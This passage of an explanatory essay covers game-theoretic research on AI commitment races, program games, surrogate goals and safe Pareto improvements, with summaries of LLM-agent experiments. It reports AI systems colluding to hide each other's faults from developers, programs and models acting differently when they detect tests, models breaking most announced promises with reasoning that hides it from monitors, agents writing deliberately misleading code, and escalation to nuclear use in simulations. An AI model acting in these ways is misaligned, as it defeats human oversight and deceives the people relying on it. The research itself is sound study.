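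Testing a program without reading its code may not reveal a bluff. An attacker might run a retaliation program through a thousand simulated attacks and see it retaliate every time. But if the program can tell tests from real attacks, its owner could have designed it not to retaliate in a real one. This bluff would deter a gullible attacker without any risk of retaliating by mistake. An attacker who suspects a bluff must again estimate whether the chance of retaliation is above 1 in 11.

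Code may also be only partly visible. Duclaux and colleagues tested eight simple programs at different levels of transparency, on a scale from 0, where a program has no information about which opponent it faces, to 1, where the opponent is fully identified. They also varied how probable it had to be that an opponent was suitable before a program would cooperate. When the required probability was 80 per cent, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared, and every simulated population reached it.

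Programs that required only 50 per cent confidence could cooperate at a transparency of 0.14, or 0.07 when the signal was based on the code's text instead of its behaviour, while those that required certainty needed full transparency. This sharp change suggests that partly readable commitments can work well, but the exact thresholds depend on the eight programs. The results also rest on an assumption about the unsolved problem in logic.

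Cooperation between programs can harm everyone else. Duclaux and colleagues worry mainly about AI systems that check each other's work for developers. If the systems can read each other well, they may agree to hide each other's faults. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) has begun testing language models in games where programs can read each other's code.

Reading code takes effort, and a player may prefer not to do it. A target that visibly never reads threats cannot be extorted, because an extortionist would gain nothing by submitting EXTORT. An attacker that never reads threats also cannot be deterred by RETALIATE. Ideally, a target would read defensive threats and ignore extortionate ones, but it would have to read a threat to know which kind it was.

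### Revealing information only on conditions

A country may have a good reason to hide its code or its forces even when openness would prevent a war. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts an example in which two countries dispute a territory. Country 1 proposes a division, and they fight if Country 2 refuses. Country 1 does not know whether Country 2 is strong.

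Suppose the territory is worth 100 points to the winner, and each side loses 10 by fighting. Country 2 has a 70 per cent chance of winning if it is strong and a 30 per cent chance if it is weak, so it expects 60 points from war if strong and 20 if weak. Country 1 thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that Country 2 is strong. Country 2 would always accept an offer of 60, which would leave Country 1 with 40. Only a weak Country 2 would accept 20, so that offer leaves Country 1 with 80 points if Country 2 is weak and an expected 20 from war if it is strong, an average of 68. Country 1 therefore offers 20, and a strong Country 2 goes to war.

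Both would do better if Country 2 could prove its strength and receive 70 points, leaving Country 1 with 30 instead of the 20 it expects from war. But inspectors who came to measure Country 2's strength would also discover a weak point in its defences. If Country 1 could then make a sneak attack that reduced Country 2's total by 20 points, Country 2 would end up with 50, less than the 60 it expects from fighting. So it keeps the inspectors out, and the two countries go to war. If Thompson is right that the Soviet Union feared sabotage, it faced a similar problem with Perimeter.

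Di Giovanni and Clifton propose a program that reveals private information only to certain other programs. Country 2's program could disclose the country's strength and weak point if Country 1's program was bound to offer 70 points and leave the weak point alone, so neither side would have to go first and trust the other. Di Giovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for such programs, under which any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least its floor, given what that player knows. The theorem also permits harsher bargains, such as one that gives Country 2 only 60.

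Another version does not require exact copies. It resembles Oesterheld's program, and with a small probability it discloses and cooperates without checking. This makes it slightly exploitable. If the probability is 1 per cent, a cheat can gain at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game.

Showing someone code does not prove that the code controls anything. A country could display RETALIATE and connect its missiles to a different program. Sharing code may also reveal the secrets that conditional disclosure is supposed to protect, because the other side can search the code for them. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest keeping private information in a separate part of the program. Alternatively, AI agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would read each other's full code and report only what the programs had decided to do and disclose. If a copy tried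 to send out anything else, the box would delete everything inside it.

Both sides would have to trust whoever built the box. They would also need compatible ways of making commitments, which *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) identifies as a practical obstacle. Di Giovanni and Clifton add that a neural network's commitments may be spread through its internal numbers, and another developer's network might not be able to recognise them unless the developers had worked together.

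## Two agents that commit without seeing each other's commitment

In a program game, each owner chooses a program without knowing what the other will submit, so both may submit inflexible programs. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that advanced AI agents could fall into the kind of race Kahn imagined, in which two superpowers hurried to publish their criminal codes.

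Kokotajlo argues that agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences, regardless of how a situation came about, are both "bullies" and "cowards". They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats even when the other side had no right to make them. A reputation for giving in would attract more threats, which is a good reason to resist, but Kokotajlo thinks the stakes are sometimes too high, or the effect on reputation too weak, for this to matter. In those cases, the agent that commits first can largely decide what the other one does.

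### Chicken with commitments

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Here are some invented payoffs.

| | B holds | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | −100 each | A gets 10, B gets −10 |
| A yields | A gets −10, B gets 10 | 0 each |

Before playing, each agent can bind itself to hold. An uncommitted agent yields to a committed one, and two uncommitted agents both yield.

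Suppose that neither agent can see whether the other has committed, and let c be the chance that the other has. Committing is then worth

10 × (1 − c) − 100 × c = 10 − 110c

and staying uncommitted is worth −10c. The two are equal when c is 0.1. In the symmetric equilibrium, therefore, each agent commits with a probability of 10 per cent, and 1 per cent of encounters end in disaster. Each agent loses 1 point on average, whereas it would get 0 if neither could commit. Commitment saved the victim 90 points in the attack game, but here it leaves both sides slightly worse off.

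The game also has two lopsided equilibria, in which one agent always commits and the other never does. Each agent prefers a different one, and they can't tell from the game which to expect.

If the agents instead move in turn and the second can see the first's move, they never collide. The first agent commits and gets 10, and the second yields and gets −10. If chance decides who goes first, each averages 0, better than the −1 they get when they commit unseen. But going first is worth 20 points more than going second, so an agent that could secure the first move would give up almost that much for it, for example by cutting short its own testing.

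Real commitments also take time to check. In an example from the 2026 bargaining agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between AI systems, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. Both may do this before either sees the other's commitment.

Suppose that each agent in the Chicken game plans to commit at a random moment in the same hour, unless it has already seen the other commit. Suppose also that a commitment takes 90 seconds to become visible. The chance that both commit is about 5 per cent, so each agent's expected loss is about 5 points. An agent that never commits loses 10 points if the other follows this plan.

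| | B races | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| A races | about −5 each | A gets 10, B gets −10 |
| A stays out | A gets −10, B gets 10 | 0 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both agents race even though both would be better off if neither did. Each has a reason to commit earlier in the hour, and a collision is more likely when the two commitments are closer together. Faster checking would help but would not end the race. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that transparency may even make aggressive commitments more attractive, because the other side will believe them.

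### Committing before understanding

In Kokotajlo's argument, the agent that commits "first" is the one that has learned less about the other, which may not be the one that commits earlier by the clock. Agents learn about each other as they think, and a capable agent may be able to predict another's commitments without meeting it. Suppose that A thinks for a minute and commits to hold, while B thinks for a day and works out what A has done. B now knows that it would lose 100 by holding and only 10 by yielding, so it yields. If B had instead committed to hold before learning anything about A, and A had foreseen this, A would have yielded. Each agent does better for itself by committing sooner, even though the pair would do better if both learned more before committing.

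The danger is that an agent commits before it understands what it is committing to. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then each resolve to punish bullies severely. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

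The two rules can give very different results. Suppose that A and B are dividing 100 units of computing power and B can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of its maximum, which is about 67 for A and 33 for B. If A has bound itself to Kalai–Smorodinsky and B to Nash, they demand a total of 117 units. (If each had chosen the other's rule, they would have left 17 units unclaimed.) Both are trying to be fair, but each punishes the other for a breach that the other did not think it was committing. This is a false trigger, although each agent has applied its own rule correctly.

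Kokotajlo also mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Things could have gone badly if she had been able to make the threat binding.

One objection is that brutal threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, while an AI could do so by altering its code, and that some AIs may be harder to retaliate against. Another objection is that an intelligent agent would see the danger coming. But it can still have a reason to commit before it has finished thinking, because waiting is also risky.

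Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem, and the Chicken game gives some reason for doubt. If an agent thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that its opponent has already committed, it does better not to commit. Agents would therefore have less reason to commit in a world where many others were stubborn. Agents that wrongly expect everyone else to give way are most at risk.

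### Commitments that depend on the other agent

One remedy is for an agent to commit to holding firm unless the other agent has also committed to holding firm, but an opponent can exploit this exception. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that an AI might prefer an unconditional commitment because it expects others to make high demands if they see it is ready to back down.

Suppose each agent in the Chicken game submits either an inflexible program that always holds or a flexible one. The flexible program yields to an inflexible one, and two flexible programs both yield. With the same payoffs as before, an agent does better with the inflexible program if it is more than 90 per cent sure that the other side will be flexible. If both agents are 95 per cent sure, both submit the inflexible program and they collide.

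*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), gives a milder example. Two people ask AI assistants to arrange a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 points to one person and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree on a slot, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Each person thinks the other will probably submit a program that gives way to an inflexible one, so both submit programs that always insist on their own preferred slot, and the assistants fail to agree. Neither person made a mistake, given what each believed. Conditional commitments prevent collisions only if enough agents are flexible and the others don't rely too heavily on that flexibility.

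Some writers on decision theory put their hopes in "updateless" agents, which follow the policy they would have wanted to commit to before they learned anything about their situation, and so have no need to rush. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), Anthony DiGiovanni accepts that being updateless could prevent careless commitments, such as one made by an agent that had overlooked a fair division, provided that the agent can convince others that it is updateless. But if two updateless agents both refuse to let the other's demand influence them, they are playing the unseen version of Chicken again. They may also start from different beliefs about how likely the other is to yield.

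The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligent AI could avoid being influenced by its opponent if it didn't simulate that opponent until it had committed. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still made a much more modest claim, that the proposal might stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating to disaster.

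### Refusing to give in

A known refusal to pay can stop extortion. In Chicken, however, refusing to yield means staying on course, so two agents that both refuse will collide.

DiGiovanni discusses a gentler version called the Fair Policy, in which an agent makes a fair demand and is more likely to reject the other side's demand the more unfair it is. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 points and get nothing if they disagree. An agent that considers 50 fair could accept a demand for 60 only 80 per cent of the time. The other side would then average 48 points by demanding 60, so it does better to ask for 50. As with Schelling's fractional threat, the punishment is only as likely as it needs to be to deter the other side. But if the other side has already bound itself to demand 60, both get nothing one time in five.

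DiGiovanni argues that the Fair Policy fully solves the problem only under one of two assumptions. The first is that nearly all agents adopt it and agree about what is fair. But agents may face important negotiations before they are very capable, and different experiences may teach them different ways to bargain. The second is that the other agent looks at the policy and chooses its best response. But an agent using the Fair Policy doesn't choose its own demand that way, in order to avoid being exploited, and the other agent may be just as cautious.

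Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has suggested a way for agents with different ideas of fairness to avoid a fight. Each prepares a list of offers, beginning with the outcome it considers fair. In Yudkowsky's example, which DiGiovanni quotes, the first offer gives both sides 100, the next gives the proposer 98 and the other side 99, and the next gives them 96 and 98. Each offer is worse for both sides than the one before, though the proposer loses more, so nobody gains by holding out for a later offer. The two lists should eventually meet at a bargain that wastes some value but is better than a fight.

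This requires both agents to take part, and DiGiovanni describes why one might refuse. Suppose a misaligned AI called Clippy expects an aligned one called Friendly to back down without a fight. If Clippy joins the procedure, Friendly will know that a disagreement is less dangerous and may ask for more, so Clippy stays out. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had refused, which is harder than verifying what Friendly actually does.

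DiGiovanni nevertheless expects that intelligent agents will usually avoid catastrophic conflict, partly because more agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one, but objects to treating this outcome as guaranteed.

### Making a collision less destructive

If agents may collide anyway, it would help to make collisions less harmful. In the Chicken game, they could agree to draw lots if both hold, with an 80 per cent chance that both back down and a 20 per cent chance that the disaster goes ahead. Each agent would then lose an average of 20 points in a collision instead of 100.

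If each agent loses 20 points in a collision instead of 100, and both still commit 10 per cent of the time, they collide in 1 per cent of encounters as before, and the expected loss from collisions falls from 1 point each to 0.2. But committing is now less dangerous, so the agents have a reason to do it more often. If each agent loses D points in a collision, where D is at least 10, the symmetric equilibrium is for each to commit with probability 10/D. With D at 20, they commit half the time and collide in a quarter of encounters, so the expected loss from collisions rises to 5 points each.

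| Cost of a collision | How often each commits if agents adjust | Expected loss if agents adjust | Expected loss if they act as before |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 20% | 2 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 50% | 5 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 0.05 |

If an agent loses less than 10 points in a collision, colliding is better than yielding to a committed opponent, so both agents always commit and always collide. Agents that adjust end up better off than they were at the start only if the loss is below 1 point.

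The agreement can help even if the agents commit more often than before. With the cost at 20, it reduces the loss as long as each agent commits less than about 22 per cent of the time. But each agent has a strong incentive to commit more often than that. Against an opponent that still commits 10 per cent of the time, committing is now worth 7 points and staying uncommitted is worth −1. Before the agreement, both were worth −1.

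### Surrogate goals

One solution is to build an agent that still bargains as if it would lose 100 in a collision, even though its owner would lose much less. This is the idea behind surrogate goals, which Tobias Baumann introduced in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017). According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld had proposed it in unpublished work the year before.

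In Baumann's example, Alice worries that Bob will threaten to kill her unless she gives him money. She changes her values so that she also cares strongly that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across ever exists. Bob can now threaten to make one. The prospect horrifies Alice, so she may still pay him, and the method doesn't stop extortion from succeeding. But if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes the sphere rather than killing her.

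The new goal should concern something rare, so that it doesn't distract Alice when nobody is threatening her. Bob must also believe that her values have changed. Alice should tell him about the change before she makes it, because afterwards she will want to keep her dread of platinum spheres secret.

Baumann also wants threats to remain about as attractive to Bob as before. A sphere of that size would weigh nearly 900 kilograms. If making it costs Bob more than killing Alice would, he will go back to threatening her life. If it costs much less, he will make more threats. And if Alice chooses a goal that makes threats harder, people like Bob may punish her by attacking her original goals, to discourage others from doing the same.

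The balance is harder to find when the target does not know the threatener's costs. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) examines this problem with a mathematical model. For example, a hostile advertising campaign might cost one threatener $80 and another $120. If the target treats burning $100 as seriously as the campaign, the first threatener will still prefer to threaten the campaign, which costs it less. The target could get both to threaten to burn money instead by reacting as strongly to burning $70, but this also makes threats cheaper for both.

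Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models a surrogate goal of this kind. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens either to harm the user or to burn an equal sum of their own money. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the other version, the company threatens to burn as much of its own money as the rumours would have cost the owner. They wanted the model to give in to both threats equally often.

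Simply explaining surrogate goals in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked much better, and so did a method that used three separate prompts, which had the fewest side effects. The first prompt had the model check whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, the second had it translate that threat into the ordinary one, and the third had it respond to the translation. The separation matters because a model may be less likely to give in when its prompt shows that the threat is harmless, and the same change in behaviour spoils the agreement in Chicken. The models tested included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far weaker than current ones, and the tests did not show whether a threatener would trust the arrangement enough to switch to the harmless threat.

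### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) call a change "safe" if it is certain to be a Pareto improvement even when nobody can predict how the negotiators will behave. Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements.

In the main example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts, which can send the army to claim the desert or hold back.

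| | Bobbesia claims it | Bobbesia holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland claims it | −3 each (war) | 2 for Aliceland, 0 for Bobbesia |
| Aliceland holds back | 0 for Aliceland, 2 for Bobbesia | 1 each |

The parliaments can instead tell their commissions to raise no army. A commission that decides to claim the desert sends only the country's leader. If both leaders turn up, there is no war and each country gets 1, but the parliaments tell the commissions to treat that meeting as worth −3. The commissions then face the same choices and rewards as before, so they should make the same decisions, and a harmless meeting replaces every war. In the symmetric equilibrium, each country claims the desert a quarter of the time, so the original arrangement leads to war one time in sixteen. Replacing those wars with meetings raises each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1.

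The pretence about the −3 is essential. Without it, both commissions would always claim the desert, because meeting the other leader would carry no penalty. Each country would then get 1. If Aliceland would otherwise have taken the desert unopposed and received 2, the change would have made it worse off.

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the commissions never choose an option if another would be better whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Each parliament's instruction must also apply only if the other parliament gives a matching one, because a country that disarmed alone would risk invasion.

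Unlike an ordinary compromise, a safe Pareto improvement does not require the two sides to agree about what would have happened without it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that if both players in a game of Chicken expect to win, neither will accept a coin toss, but both can still accept a change that improves every possible outcome.

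They also show how to do this without asking anyone to pretend. Their version of Chicken also lets the second player concede completely, which gives the first player 8 points and the second player 0. The second player would never choose this voluntarily. But if the players agree in advance to use it in some cases and to make payments to each other, they can create a new game in which every outcome is better for at least one player and worse for neither.

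| Outcome | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. The disaster is less severe, but swerving is also more attractive. These changes offset each other, so in the symmetric equilibrium each player still dares one time in six.

This isn't possible in the earlier Chicken game, because whenever at least one agent yields, the payoffs add up to 0, the most the two can get between them. Only the collision can be improved, and improving it alone encourages agents to commit more often. The players would have to bring in money from elsewhere. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest selling an outsider a bet on the result, and find that this works in nearly every game in which the players' total payoff can vary.

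### Renegotiating after a collision

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé build a fallback into the programs. A renegotiation program computes what would happen if both sides ran their ordinary bargaining programs. If the result would be wasteful and both sides propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise, each runs its ordinary program. The two assistants that failed to arrange a meeting could fall back on the third slot, which is neither's first choice but is better than not meeting.

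The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example with higher stakes. Two agents are negotiating over the values of a successor AI. Agent A demands a 50 per cent share. Agent B demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. With renegotiation, they make the same demands, but if they fail to agree, each tries to seize control without using a doomsday device, so more of the world may survive.

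DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that each player will prefer a renegotiation program if it is certain that others will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate. But the players may want different improvements, which brings back the original bargaining problem. They solve this by having each program list a set of outcomes it would accept, depending on the other program's list. Under similar assumptions, no player then ends up with less than it would get from the efficient outcome it likes least. In the Chicken game, that outcome is yielding to a committed opponent, so each agent would lose at most 10 points in a collision instead of 100.

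This guarantee is valuable to an agent that would have collided anyway, but it could also make collisions far more common. If a collision is no worse than yielding, an agent loses nothing by always committing. Two agents that reason this way each lose 10 points in every encounter, compared with an average of 1 in the original game.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda distinguishes two rules for keeping demands unchanged. Under the first, an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side agrees to the fallback. The other side then isn't penalized for agreeing, but both agents might still always commit because they expect a fallback, as in the Chicken game. Under the second, stricter rule, an agent demands only what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other side would refuse the fallback. In the agenda's example, an agent that demands 60 per cent whether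 or not the other side agrees satisfies the first rule, but it breaks the second if it would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known there would be no fallback.

The stricter rule is hard to verify because expectations can influence decisions made long before any negotiation. The agenda quotes Oesterheld's worry about someone who plans to hand their resources in 20 years to an AI with a surrogate goal, and who trains their AI systems differently in the meantime because of that plan. The agenda also suggests that surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that chooses its demands first, knowing that future threats will be harmless, has an incentive to demand more, whereas one that already has the surrogate goal will want to avoid threats against that goal and will choose its demands accordingly.

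Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. They might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, which is a sensible precaution against misalignment. But if a war between AIs had killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests allowing an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach a human.

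## Binding an agent built on a language model

The theory of commitment races assumes that an agent can fix in advance how it will act. Most AI agents today are language models connected to software that lets them send messages, run code and spend money. An agent's operator, the person or company that deploys it, can usually rewrite its instructions, replace the model or switch it off. An agent can therefore threaten to retaliate without being able to guarantee that it will.

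Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI agent to buy parts. The agent tells a supplier's agent that it will cancel every order if the supplier passes the manufacturer's designs to a rival. Cancelling would also leave the manufacturer without parts, so the supplier may doubt the threat. The manufacturer could try to make it binding in several ways.

| Means | Who can undo it | What can trigger it | What another agent can check |
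|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Anyone who can edit the prompt | Whatever the model takes to be a breach | Very little, since the agent may run on a different prompt |
| Fine-tuning | Anyone who can retrain or replace the model | Events that the model treats like its training examples | How the model behaves in tests |
| Fixed program outside the model | Whoever controls the computer | Events that the program can detect | The code, but not whether it is running |
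| Funds in a smart contract | Nobody, if the code has no way to cancel | Records on the blockchain, or reports from a data service | The code and the sum at stake |
| Delegated sub-agent | Whoever controls its account or computer | Its own reading of its orders | Its orders, but not how it will read them |
| Attesting hardware | The operator, by disconnecting it | Whatever triggers the software it runs | Which software the chip loaded |

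### Instructions, training and outside programs

An instruction in the prompt, the text a model reads before it acts, is the easiest commitment to make and to remove. It can also fail while it is still in place. In their experiments with surrogate goals, Oesterheld and colleagues wanted models to take threats to burn money seriously, but some models interpreted "burning money" to mean wasting it and gave in to threats that should not have mattered to them. The team also asked each model about each threat 20 times because its answer could change. An instruction to retaliate may therefore only make retaliation more likely, which is a kind of fractional threat with a probability that nobody set.

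Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so the effects persist when someone edits the prompt. But the manufacturer can go back to the old weights or use another model. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that a user who dislikes a commitment built into an agent's weights can shut the agent down. Training also leaves the trigger vague. A model that has learned from examples to punish leaks might punish a supplier for sending drawings to its own subcontractor.

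A fixed program outside the model is a firmer commitment. It could cancel the orders whenever a monitoring service finds the designs on a rival's server, and nothing the supplier's agent writes to the model would stop it. But the manufacturer still controls the computer. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that when an owner commits through code, others may be unable to inspect all of it, and the owner may change it after they have looked.

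The agent could instead hand the decision to a second agent and order it to ignore later pleas. If the manufacturer runs both agents, it can stop both. If an outside company runs the second one, the manufacturer loses some control, but the supplier can pay that company not to retaliate, as the seller in Schelling's example could pay to cancel the house buyer's bet.

Hardware attestation helps the supplier's agent detect whether the manufacturer has shown it one program and is running another. As a computer loads software, a chip calculates a short fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a secret key built into the chip. The supplier's agent can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the code it has read. The agent has to trust the chip's maker, and it learns only what software was loaded. The manufacturer could still unplug the computer or take away the program's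 authority to cancel orders.

### Money that nobody can take back

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. It can hold money and release it under set conditions. If the code has no way to cancel or change the contract, even its author can't get the money back early. Anyone can read the code and see how much money the contract holds, so smart contracts are the closest practical equivalent of the programs in a program game.

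A smart contract can control only what it holds. It can't cancel an order for parts, but it could hold a deposit from each company and destroy both deposits if the supplier leaks the designs. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of test games for language-model agents, includes a simpler arrangement in which each side posts a small deposit before cooperating and forfeits it if it breaks the agreement.

A smart contract also can't detect a leak by itself, so it needs a data service to report one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* says smart contracts can't be used without a reliable digital connection to such sources. If the service reports a leak by mistake, or because someone bribed its operator, the contract destroys the deposits even though nobody has leaked anything.

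With a smaller deposit, the manufacturer can tolerate a higher chance of such mistakes. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year of a leak that would cost the manufacturer $200,000, an expected loss of $20,000. Requiring deposits of $1 million each cuts the chance to 1 per cent but raises the manufacturer's loss from a leak to $1.2 million. The expected loss from leaks is then $12,000, so the manufacturer gains only if the yearly chance of a false report is below 0.8 per cent. If deposits of $500,000 deter leaks equally well, the expected loss from leaks is $7,000 and the limit rises to 2.6 per cent.

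### Why published weights are not readable code

Another agent can read a short program such as RETALIATE and see what it will do in each case, but it would learn much less from a language model's published weights. A large model can have a trillion weights, and none of them contains a rule about retaliation. The model's response is calculated from huge numbers of weights, the prompt and usually some randomness. An agent with a copy of the model can test it on any prompt, but cannot test every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10<sup>5,000</sup> possible prompts that are 1,000 tokens long.

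Language models are fairly good at reading ordinary code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner asked models to predict whether each of 239 programs written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed the comments and disguised the names of the strategies, and 84 per cent when they scrambled every name in the code. Models had more trouble with programs that made random choices.

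That accuracy is enough to deter an attacker, which expects to lose about 82 points in the attack game if it is 84 per cent sure that it faces a working RETALIATE program. But it is far too low for a program that punishes others for what is in their code. Even if such a program misjudged only 1 in 100 peaceful programs and met one new program a year, it would exceed the 0.8 per cent limit on false triggers in the earlier example of a retaliation device. Current models are much stronger than o4-mini and probably make fewer mistakes, but they would have to make very few to stay within that limit.

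Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents built on the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. The programs played ten rounds, and then each agent could read the other's program and write a new one. Each run had ten such exchanges, and each pairing had ten runs. Some agents aimed only for a high score, some were also told to avoid deception, and others were told to deceive when it helped. Only the agents told to deceive often wrote programs meant mainly to mislead, so code can be misleading even when it is open to inspection. These agents did not score much higher than their opponents.

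In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time. They relied less on reading the opponent's code and more on strategies like tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. Tit-for-tat is a policy of retaliation, but it works because the two sides meet again and one defection does little harm. It would not help in the attack game, where there may be no next round after the first attack.

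### Tests that a model may recognise

Another agent could stage fake breaches and see whether the model retaliates. If the model suspects a test, its response is weak evidence of what it would do after a real breach. For example, if it retaliates in all 100 staged breaches but suspects a test in 96 of them, only the other four show how it acts when it doesn't suspect a test.

The model might have behaved the same way without its suspicions, but a cautious tester would give full weight only to the other four cases. A model that retaliates only 47 per cent of the time would retaliate in all four about one time in twenty. The tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the model's true rate of retaliation is above 47 per cent.

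In the attack game, this is still far more than the 1 in 11 needed to deter. Before trusting the agent, its operator also needs evidence that the model seldom retaliates by mistake, which is much harder to get. To be equally confident that it does so in fewer than 0.8 per cent of harmless cases, the tester would need about 370 trustworthy tests with no mistakes. If only 4 per cent of tests are trustworthy, the tester would have to run more than 9,000.

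### Promises with and without enforcement

Language models often break promises that nothing enforces. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six standard games with three to five players. In one, somebody has to volunteer to take a loss or everyone suffers a large one. The researchers told the model what it and the other players had publicly announced, and the model then chose its action in private. In 56.6 per cent of scenarios, it did not do what it had announced.

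Some of the broken promises were harmless. If three players have announced that they will volunteer and one is enough, one of them can back out without hurting anybody. But most of the broken promises served the model's own interests, and the models' written reasoning usually showed no awareness of breaking a promise. Monitoring that reasoning for signs of bad faith would have given little warning.

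The researchers also wrote the announcements themselves, so that every model would face the same choices. A model may be less likely to keep a promise that somebody else made for it than one it made itself. Shi and colleagues expect that models that break assigned promises would probably break their own too. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test it.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), by Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, studies agents that make their own promises. Two copies of the same model each cross a small board, giving up a red or blue chip for each coloured square. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they may need each other's help. A player earns 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip it has left. The players can promise to give up chips for each other's later moves, but they can refuse when those moves come.

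Six models played on 80 boards. They failed to make about a third of the payments they had promised, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The failure rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for the smaller of two Qwen models.

In another version, the players negotiated a contract before the first move and the game enforced it. If a player stepped on a square that the contract covered, the game automatically took the chip from the other player, and a player who could not supply the chip scored zero. Total rewards rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. The wording of the contract also affected the results. The table gives results for boards on which neither player could finish alone.

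| Arrangement | How often both players finished |
|---|---:|
| Promises that either player could break | 61% |
| Contract in ordinary language, which another model interpreted | 46% |
| Contract in code, which the game carried out | 79% |

Players with ordinary-language contracts did worse than players with no contract, although the model that interpreted the contracts was highly accurate. The players seem to have relied on the contracts too much. The contracts covered slightly too few squares on average, but players who had one proposed fewer additional deals and often cited it when refusing an offer.

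Binding contracts mainly helped the weaker player. On boards where only one player needed help, that player's average reward was 68 per cent higher with a coded contract, while the stronger player's did not change significantly. The theory of program games does not guarantee such a good outcome, because binding commitments can support extortion just as well. But Wyse and colleagues tested promises to help and did not let players commit to punishing each other. The players also faced copies of themselves, and most models played each board only once for each type of contract.

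Both players had to accept these contracts. This matters because players who can only bind themselves separately to pay each other for cooperating still will not cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. *CoopEval* (2026), which has language-model agents design contracts and vote on them, cites this 2005 result by Jackson and Wilkie.

### Threats in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, studied threats that did not bind the models that made them. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played a copy of itself. Payne cites a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, which found that several earlier models tended to escalate in simpler conflicts.

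On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and chose an action. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, and the action did not have to match the announcement. The opponent chose at the same time and saw the announcement only on the next turn. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

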